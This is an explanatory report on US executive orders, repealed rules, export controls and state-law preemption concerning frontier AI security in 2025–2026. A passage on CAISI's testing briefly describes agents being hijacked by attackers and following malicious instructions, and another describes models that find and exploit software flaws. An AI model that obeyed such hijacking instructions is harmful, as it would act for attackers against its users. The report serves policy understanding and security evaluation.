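# US executive action on frontier AI security, 2025–2026: why orders were delayed or narrowed, and how they compare with statute

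## What an executive order can and cannot do about AI

An executive order is a signed, written directive from the US president to federal agencies. In 2025 and 2026, President Donald Trump and his officials used executive orders, restrictions on individual developers and a voluntary accord with six technology companies to make policy on the security of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several of these measures came late or lost provisions, and at least one draft stalled. To understand why, readers need to know whom an order can command and how many offices handle a draft before the president sees it.

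### Whom an order commands

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer, that the power nonetheless counts as an inherent part of the presidency. George Washington issued one of the earliest orders when he asked the heads of his departments for a clear account of their affairs. Most orders still tell people who work for the president what to do.

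Companies do not work for the president, so he can bind them only with a power he already holds under the Constitution or a statute. In domestic matters, that nearly always means a statute. Richards gives the example of the Defense Production Act, in which Congress authorized the president to make firms put national-defense contracts ahead of other work and to allocate materials. In April 2020, during the pandemic, Trump signed an order finding that meat and poultry met the Act's criteria and delegating to the secretary of agriculture the power to require performance of food-supply contracts.

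President Joe Biden based part of his 2023 AI order on the same Act. He used it to compel companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing any system above a certain level of capability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Without the Act, compliance with that provision would have been voluntary.

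For AI developers, Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is closer to a request than a requirement. It invokes the Constitution and the laws in general terms but cites no statute that would give the president power over developers. Agencies "shall" design a testing framework within 60 days, but developers "would be able to" submit models to it. The section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Agencies must also stay within existing law and the money Congress has appropriated, and the order gives nobody a right to sue the government.

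Even without a suitable statute, a president has some influence over companies. The government buys a great deal of software, and he can tell agencies what to buy, as Trump did for AI models in July 2025 with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He can also tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first. The June order does this for hacking with AI, but Congress had already defined the crimes it lists, such as breaking into a computer.

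On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) notes that the instruction covers only non-statutory material. Congress wrote the legal definition of artificial intelligence into Title 15 of the United States Code, so the president cannot change it by order. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* reports that, for now, the order uses that definition for the new term, and that it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to send Congress draft language for another definition.

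### Rules, letters, agreements and statutes

Some other instruments affect companies more directly than an executive order does, and others less directly. An agency rule is a regulation that applies to everyone in some class. An agency can issue one only under a power granted by Congress, and it usually has to publish a proposal and take comments first. One example is the Commerce Department's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which covered exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some models, though Commerce issued it as an interim final rule without first publishing a proposal for comment.

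The Commerce Department can also use its export-control powers to require a single company, by letter, to get a license for a particular product. It sent such a letter to the chip designer Nvidia in August 2022 about sales of its best AI processors to China. These letters bind the recipient immediately, but its competitors may face no equivalent requirement.

A voluntary agreement is not legally binding. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, provides for outside reviews and internal checks on models but appears to carry no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. A company that ignores such an agreement risks embarrassment and official displeasure, which may matter a lot if it needs federal contracts or export licenses.

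A statute needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. It can create duties, penalties and new agencies that an order alone cannot. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, for example, set up a federal research program and supplied the Title 15 definition. A president can propose a statute, as the White House did in 2026 with a National Policy Framework for AI that would displace state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the framework as a proposal on 1 July 2026, and until Congress acts it has less legal effect than even the most modest order.

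### How a draft reaches the president, and where it stops

*Executive Order 11030* (1962), issued by President John F. Kennedy and still in force with later amendments, sets out the official process for preparing executive orders. The agency that originates an order sends a draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and policy, with a letter explaining the order's purpose and how it relates to existing law. If OMB's director approves the draft, the attorney general reviews its form and legality. The Office of the Federal Register then checks it for clerical errors and forwards it to the president.

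In practice, according to Richards, who draws on a scholar's interviews with former officials, an order begins either when the president asks for one or when an agency needs him to impose a policy on other agencies because it lacks the authority to do so itself. Someone in the executive branch writes a first draft. OMB circulates it to every agency with an interest, and the agencies comment on policy and law. The draft commonly goes through at least three versions and three rounds of comment as they argue over exact wording. Presidents seldom take part at this stage. After the legal review, the White House staff secretary, who manages the papers that go to the president, checks that the relevant White House staff agree. The draft then goes to the president with the legal certification and a memo listing any remaining disagreements.

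The Office of Legal Counsel, a small office in the Justice Department, conducts the legal review of every proposed executive order, according to the department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page. BuzzFeed News' *Here's The Justice Department Memo On Trump's Refugee And Travel Immigration Ban*, published when the department released the office's memo on Trump's first travel ban, described the review as a narrow one that does not consider whether an order would survive a constitutional challenge. The memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Proposed Executive Order Entitled, "Protecting the Nation from Foreign Terrorist Entry"* (2017), is dated 27 January, the day Trump signed the order.

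A draft can stop at almost any of these steps. Agencies may disagree about which of them should lead, or only about a number. In May 2026 the White House was still trying to settle how many days of access to new models the government would have, while AI companies pressed for fewer, according to a report in The Information relayed by TAG24's *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had 90 days and the signed text has 30. Kennedy's order sets no time limit for the comments or the reviews, so an office that dislikes a draft can slow it by continuing to object. A draft that OMB or the attorney general formally disapproves may still go to the president if a statement of the reasons goes with it. A White House that skips the procedure faces no penalty, and presidents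 have issued important orders without following it.

The president then decides whether to sign. He can call off a signing at any moment, and no law requires him to explain why. Trump did give a reason when he cancelled a ceremony on 21 May 2026, a few hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that he did not like parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, as Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

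After the president signs an order, it goes to the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The law requires publication of orders that have general applicability and legal effect, but exempts those that apply only to agencies and their staff. The Federal Register published the order of 2 June three days later as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Agencies must then carry out the order, and one that misses a deadline answers to the White House, because outsiders cannot enforce the deadline in court.

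### Why a model that finds software flaws worries governments

The AI orders of 2026 grew out of AI models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider read data or run commands that the owner never meant to allow. Finding such a flaw used to take a skilled person days or months. In spring 2026, models appeared that could find and exploit serious flaws on their own and in large numbers. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) says Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the administration to change course.

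If an AI model finds an error in a bank's payment software, the bank's engineers can use the finding to write a repair, called a patch, but a thief can also use it to write a program that steals money. Both need the same information, so it is hard to build a model that helps the engineers without helping the thief.

Timing matters a great deal because vulnerabilities are slow to fix. The software's maker has to write and test a patch, and then every hospital or power company that runs the program has to install it, sometimes on old machines that it cannot easily switch off. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so if both sides get a powerful model on the same day, the attacker probably gains more at first. Giving defenders the model some weeks earlier means they can fix the most serious vulnerabilities before anyone else starts looking for them.

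Early government access and trusted partners recur in the drafts. Early government access means that federal agencies test a model before its developer releases it to others. Trusted partners are selected organizations, such as banks or utilities, that receive the model before the public does so that they can repair their defenses. Anthropic had already tried something similar through Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organizations access to Mythos while the company withheld the model from general release.

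How much a head start helps is debatable. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a set of short reactions from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, includes two reasons to doubt its value. Raul Brens Jr. points out that the government took roughly two months to coordinate a response to Mythos, and he doubts that 30 days would give slower institutions enough time. Safa Shahwan Edwards adds that many local authorities and small operators lack the staff to use such a model even if they have it. Both objections seem right, but they are stronger arguments against relying on a short head start than against having one.

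### The agencies and what they want

The government defends networks and also breaks into foreign ones, which is one reason its agencies have conflicting priorities.

The Commerce Department promotes American business and also licenses sensitive exports, so its officials have reason both to promote AI exports and to restrict some of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the department's standards institute. CAISI led the government's testing of models for national-security risks, including cyber risks, and has an interest in remaining the office that developers deal with. deBlanc-Knowles warns that the June order may leave companies unsure whom to contact because it creates a separate classified track for cyber testing.

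The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wants to use advanced AI and to protect its networks from AI used by others. The National Security Agency (NSA), its signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has an interest in seeing new models early for both purposes. Jen Roberts, another Atlantic Council contributor, expects that an ongoing record of frontier models' offensive capabilities would inform American offensive doctrine as well as defense. The June order has the NSA's director determine which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

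Homeland Security's role falls to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. CISA officials want the operators least able to buy defensive tools to have them, including the strongest models where appropriate. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of these operators.

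Treasury looks after financial stability, and banks were among the first institutions to worry about models that find software flaws. TAG24 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the push inside the administration for some kind of safeguard, while David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former "AI czar", favored leaving the industry alone. The June order also directs Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would share newly found flaws and coordinate patches.

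The National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from the White House, has an interest in one common process centered there instead of several competing ones. According to Broadband Breakfast's summary of press reports, the May draft called for the director's office to help develop the procedure for evaluating models.

The president's science adviser, formally the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, argues within the White House for research and fast development. Michael Kratsios held the post when he, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Its recommendations were meant to advance what they called the president's vision of "global AI dominance".

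### Timeline of the seven cases

- 20 January 2025: On his first day back in office Trump revoked Biden's AI order of 2023. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, and his administration cut back other security rules during the year.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) treats as the forerunner of the June order.
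- 21 May 2026: Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models and cybersecurity.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary framework for early government access.
- During 2026: Federal officials placed restrictions on single AI companies.
- August 2026: A draft order for an industry-funded regulator of frontier developers circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which relied on two people who had viewed a draft.
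- 29 September 2026: Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. On 3 December officials and the companies set the first target dates, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

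## The security rules repealed or cut back in 2025

When Trump took office in January 2025, he inherited four federal measures on AI security. By mid-June his administration had changed or ended all four. It revoked Biden's 2023 order requiring developers of large models to report to the government. Biden had also signed a cybersecurity order four days before leaving office that gave agencies tasks on AI and cyber defense, and the new administration cut most of the AI tasks. It told officials not to enforce an export rule, issued the same week as the cybersecurity order, that limited where companies could send advanced chips and the weights of some models. It also gave a new name and mission to the AI Safety Institute, which had tested new models by agreement with their developers.

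### The duty to report large training runs

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term roughly meant a large general-purpose model that is very good at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. One of the order's three examples was a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities automatically, the ability that alarmed the White House in spring 2026.

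Section 4.2 required companies to report any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) and how they guarded them. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Commerce's standards institute, NIST, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, on finding software flaws and writing exploits, on influencing real or virtual events, and on self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had little to report. The section did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model.

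Commerce was supposed to define which models the duty covered. Until it did, the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) over the whole of training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data center, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, but it would take longer in practice because real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum.

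The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act. Some Republicans and industry groups argued that Congress had never meant the Act to cover safety tests of commercial software. No court settled the question before the repeal. Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have put the reports on a regular schedule, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

Section 4.2 also drew on another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Biden relied on the emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for hacking. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024 and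 had not finalized them a year later.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda and gave no separate reason for this one. Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on 23 January. Its opening section describes it as revoking AI policies that act as barriers to innovation, although a later section refers to Order 14110 as already revoked. The new order required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance", and where that took time they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The budget office got 60 days to revise two memoranda on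 how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers got 180 days to write an action plan.

Order 14179 says very little about security. It cites barriers to innovation and calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but it does not mention test results, training thresholds or the Defense Production Act. Order 14110 was very long and also covered civil rights, workers and consumer protection, and the 2024 Republican platform had attacked it for hindering innovation and for what the party called its left-wing ideas. It's hard to tell whether anyone in the new administration specifically objected to the reporting duty, or whether it was repealed only because it was part of Order 14110.

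The repeal came too late to affect much of the order's security work. Most of the one-off tasks in its safety section had deadlines of 270 days or less, so they were due by 26 July 2024. These included Treasury's report on AI-related cyber risks for banks and pilot projects at the Pentagon and Homeland Security that used AI to find flaws in government systems. The repeal mainly affected continuing duties, such as the companies' reports and the yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure.

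### The AI clauses of the January 2025 cybersecurity order

Trump amended Executive Order 14144, which Biden had signed on 16 January 2025, rather than repealing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the amending order, Executive Order 14306 of 6 June 2025, as a set of line edits to remove text and policies that the administration disliked. All the AI clauses were instructions to federal agencies and required nothing of private companies.

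The table shows the original clauses (Federal Register, 2025) beside the replacement in *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025).

| Clause | Biden's text, January 2025 | After Trump's edits, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The Energy Department starts a pilot with private operators on using AI to defend energy infrastructure, within 180 days after a Pentagon research contest on AI and cybersecurity ends | Removed |
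| (b) | The Pentagon sets up a program to use advanced AI models for cyber defense, within 270 days | Removed |
| (c) | NIST, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation favor funding for large labeled datasets, and open existing datasets to academic researchers, within 150 days | Funding removed; the agencies must still open existing datasets, by 1 November 2025 |
| (d) | The same four bodies give priority to research on human-AI cooperation in cyber defense, the security of AI-written code, secure design of AI systems, and recovery from incidents involving AI, within 150 days | Removed |
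| (e) | The Pentagon, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence handle flaws in AI software through their existing procedures for software vulnerabilities, within 150 days | Kept, with a deadline of 1 November 2025 and more White House offices involved in coordination |

Trump also deleted a sentence from the introduction saying that the government must accelerate AI development and deployment. This is odd because his administration wanted to accelerate both, and the deletion may only reflect a general dislike of telling agencies to spend money.

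The timing probably explains some of the edits. The work required by the three clauses with 150-day limits was due on 15 June, nine days after Trump signed. The new date gave agencies another four and a half months for the work that was not cut.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) justified the order as a correction of "problematic elements" in earlier ones. It said the order would refocus AI cybersecurity efforts on finding and managing vulnerabilities "rather than censorship", CyberScoop reported. CyberScoop suggested this might refer to a report by congressional Republicans claiming the Biden administration had used AI to promote censorship. The White House did not immediately answer CyberScoop's questions.

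The explanation doesn't fit the text well. None of Biden's five clauses dealt with speech or online content. Trump kept clause (e), on managing vulnerabilities, but removed the energy pilot in clause (a), which could have included vulnerability detection and automatic patching. The law firm A&O Shearman described the change more plainly as the end of certain government-led research on AI and cybersecurity.

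How much these cuts weakened security is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that Order 14144 came so late in Biden's term that agencies never started many of its projects. The removed clauses were therefore mostly plans, and nobody can say how good the resulting programs would have been. The Pentagon program would have been due by 13 October 2025, about half a year before the models that frightened officials appeared. The research on AI-written code would also have been useful, though a few months of funding seldom changes much.

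Outside the AI section, the June order dropped a requirement for government contractors to attest that they develop software securely. The Congressional Research Service says contractors are now only encouraged to follow NIST's guidance. The government kept some role in software security, though, because Trump told NIST to publish guidance by 2 September 2025 on how to install patches securely and reliably.

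### The AI diffusion rule

Unlike the two orders, the AI diffusion rule was a regulation that bound companies directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it under export-control powers that come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau released the text on 13 January 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025) and officially published it on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

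The rule would have required a license to ship the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, subject to exceptions. Kharon, a firm that tracks sanctions and trade risks, describes three tiers of countries. Close allies could buy chips with few or no restrictions, most other countries faced limits, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced the tightest restrictions. The law firm Steptoe adds that the rule contained the first export controls on model weights. These applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

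On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. On the same day, the bureau published guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting Chinese developers train models with American chips, and on how to keep shipments from being diverted.

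The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. The bureau promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement "in the future", and both took eighteen months. Until then, the rule remained in the regulations, but officials declined to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure about parts of the rule that had restated older guidance.

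The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers only chips. It formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports. Its main new provision addresses remote access, since a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in a third country without importing any chips. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. By Nvidia's published specifications, that is about 750 of its H100 chips, which is small for an AI data center. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia,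 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some American-owned buyers.

Federal agencies seem to have disagreed about the rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security unusually stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. The firm also questions the rule's legal basis. The bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority to remote access, both of which anyone suing over the rule will presumably cite.

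### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after the president signed Order 14110, and placed it within NIST. No statute created the institute, and it could not require anything of developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Because the institute relied on NIST's general authority and these agreements, it could continue after Trump revoked the order.

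Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. He complained that people had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the new center would help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure. He made it the industry's main government contact for testing and voluntary standards. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses or malign influence, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

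The new mission changed security testing less than the name suggests. The institute had already been testing models for cyber and biological risks and relying on voluntary cooperation. The broader idea of safety, which could cover almost any harm from AI, mostly disappeared. The repeal of Order 14110 changed CAISI's position more than the new mission did. While the order was in force, a developer that refused to work with the institute still had to give Commerce its red-team results. After the repeal, CAISI had to rely on companies that were willing to share them, and it did not sign agreements with several other large developers until May 2026.

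### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The action plan that Trump had ordered in January appeared on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline. Most of it concerns lighter regulation, exports and faster construction of data centers. It also warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national-security risks through cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The administration had therefore officially accepted the worry behind the reporting duty it had repealed six months earlier, though it proposed a different response.

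CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with developers and with agencies that had relevant expertise. The plan recommended hiring leading researchers for this work and keeping the tests up to date. CAISI was also to assess models from China and other adversaries. Homeland Security was to set up a center where companies and agencies could share information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure, and agencies were to prepare for incidents involving AI systems. The plan did not recommend that Congress or the president make testing compulsory.

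CAISI carried out some of this within a few months. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center's testers had found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it had fixed them. At the end of that month CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, comparing them with American models on several kinds of task and testing how easily an attacker could hijack agents built on them. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the American models.

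These examples show that voluntary testing can find real problems, but not how CAISI would learn about a dangerous model from a developer that didn't want to disclose it. Most of the plan's recommendations also had no deadline, so agencies could put them off for a long time. GovCIO Media, a trade publication on government technology, noted in June 2026 that several of the plan's priorities still needed action by Congress to become permanent.

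### The case for the repeals and the case against

The administration argued mainly that forms, licenses and compliance offices slowed American companies in their race with China. It also argued that heavy rules would burden small developers more than large ones, which can afford lawyers. Officials added that export rules treating friendly countries as second-tier customers would harm American diplomacy.

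The argument is strongest against the diffusion rule, which would have affected chip sales worldwide and which both allied governments and chipmakers opposed. Even there, the administration partly reversed course in November 2026, when it added license requirements for five countries because it feared that chips sent there would be diverted. The diffusion rule had tried to address the same risk through worldwide licensing, a far broader and clumsier approach.

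The argument is much weaker against the reporting duty. Very few companies could afford a training run of 10^26 operations in early 2025, and those companies already tested their models and recorded the results. Sending those records to Commerce would have taken some staff time and created some risk of leaks. Neither Order 14179 nor the White House's account of the June order estimates what any of the repealed AI provisions cost. A better objection is that computing power is a crude guide to danger. As training methods improve, a new model below the threshold can match the capabilities of an older one above it, so officials would have had to keep revising the threshold.

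Supporters of the reporting duty worried about the information the government would lose. Developers are usually the first to learn that a model has dangerous capabilities, and they have commercial reasons to say little about them before release. Order 14110 gave officials a right to the test results and, perhaps more usefully, to advance notice of large training runs and details of how companies protected the weights. In discussing the June 2025 order, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine how well the private sector could act without federal direction and resources.

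The repeal of the reporting duty probably mattered more for developers that had no testing agreement with CAISI than for Anthropic, which was already one of the two that did. For developers without an agreement, officials lost both the test results and the right to ask for them under the order. The duty might have given the White House earlier warning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because Anthropic would have had to report the training run and any results on software exploits if the model passed the computing threshold. But the testing agreement gave the government another way to learn about the model.

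## The December 2025 order against state AI laws

After Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, the only binding US safety duties on frontier developers came from the states. California had just enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold money from states that had them. A draft had leaked three weeks earlier, and the White House had reportedly put it on hold.

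### From the leak to the signing

The White House first tried to get Congress to preempt state AI laws, or override them with federal law. In 2025 it backed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). On 18 November Trump endorsed a second attempt, through the annual defense bill.

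A six-page draft order, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", leaked the next day. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, would have a role in most of the agency work the draft called for. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) thought Trump might sign it as early as 21 November. Two unnamed sources said that day that the White House had paused the draft, according to Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* (2025). The White House did not comment.

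Members of both parties had objected by then. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said states must keep the right to make their own AI laws. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, called the draft unlawful and criticized its threat to rural broadband money. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) notes that some governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, had also resisted the attempts in Congress.

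Reuters' sources gave no reason for the pause, but these objections, the defense bill, or both may explain it. The Decoder's *Trump drafts executive order to block states*, citing Punchbowl News, described the draft as a fallback in case Congress left the moratorium out of that bill. If so, the White House had little reason to sign while negotiations continued. Congress did leave the moratorium out, and Trump signed the order in December.

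### What changed between the draft and the signed order

The news site Transformer published the full draft. The table below takes the draft's text from *Rumored Trump EO*, a copy on the forum LessWrong that the poster made with ChatGPT and checked only quickly. Very small differences in wording may therefore be copying errors. The signed text comes from the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

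| Provision | Leaked draft, November 2025 | Signed order, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Criticizes California's and Colorado's laws, and blames such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | Criticizes only Colorado's law; adds that the administration must work with Congress on a standard that also protects children, copyright and communities |
| Litigation task force | Challenges state AI laws | Challenges state AI laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national framework |
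| List of state laws | Commerce lists laws that conflict with federal policy | Commerce lists "onerous" laws that conflict with federal policy, and may also list laws that promote innovation |
| Broadband money | States with listed laws lose some funds | States with "onerous" listed laws lose the same funds |
| Other federal grants | Agencies consider making states promise not to enforce such laws in any year they receive money | Agencies consider the same promise for the grant's performance period |
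| Requests to the FCC and FTC | Both agencies consider ways to preempt state laws | Unchanged |
| Proposed legislation | Preempts conflicting state laws, with no exceptions | Must spare lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, states' own use of AI, and other topics the White House may add |

The White House softened the order's tone more than its substance. Removing the attack on California, for example, did little to protect the state's law, SB 53. The Commerce Department still had to identify laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and reporting.

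The exceptions in the last row are the largest concession, but they limit only what the White House may propose to Congress. The Justice Department can still sue over a state's child-safety law. The exceptions do not cover frontier safety.

### Why an order cannot preempt a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and valid agency regulations override state law. An executive order issued without authority from Congress cannot, so every state AI law remained as enforceable as it had been before Trump signed the order.

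Congress can preempt state law explicitly. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, usually because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs the federal one. But the state law has to conflict with an existing federal law, and Congress had passed none on frontier safety when Trump signed the order.

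The order therefore told the attorney general to argue in court that existing law invalidates some state AI laws. One argument it suggested concerns interstate commerce. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* notes that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published a very similar argument in September. The argument is difficult to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

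Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, went further, telling MS NOW (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*) that without Congress the president has no authority to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them. He is probably right about punishment, because conditions on federal money need a basis in statute. But he overstated the limits on challenges, since three months later a federal court let the Justice Department join a lawsuit against Colorado.

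### The task force and the Colorado case

The order gave the attorney general, Pam Bondi, 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. She did so on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Under her memo, Bondi or an appointee leads the task force, and the other members come from senior offices of the Justice Department, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

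In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit over Colorado's SB 24-205, the "algorithmic discrimination" law that the order criticizes. The law required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discriminatory results and to disclose how they did so. It defined these as systems that play a substantial part in decisions about such things as jobs, schooling and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI had filed the suit on 9 April, before the law took effect. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to alter its Grok model's output, and the Commerce Clause by reaching conduct outside Colorado.

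The Justice Department instead argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies guard against unintended discriminatory effects but exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The court allowed the department to intervene. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* quotes Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the department's Civil Rights Division, on the decision. Bondi's memo did not list her division, although Bondi could add members, so it is unclear how much the task force was involved in the case.

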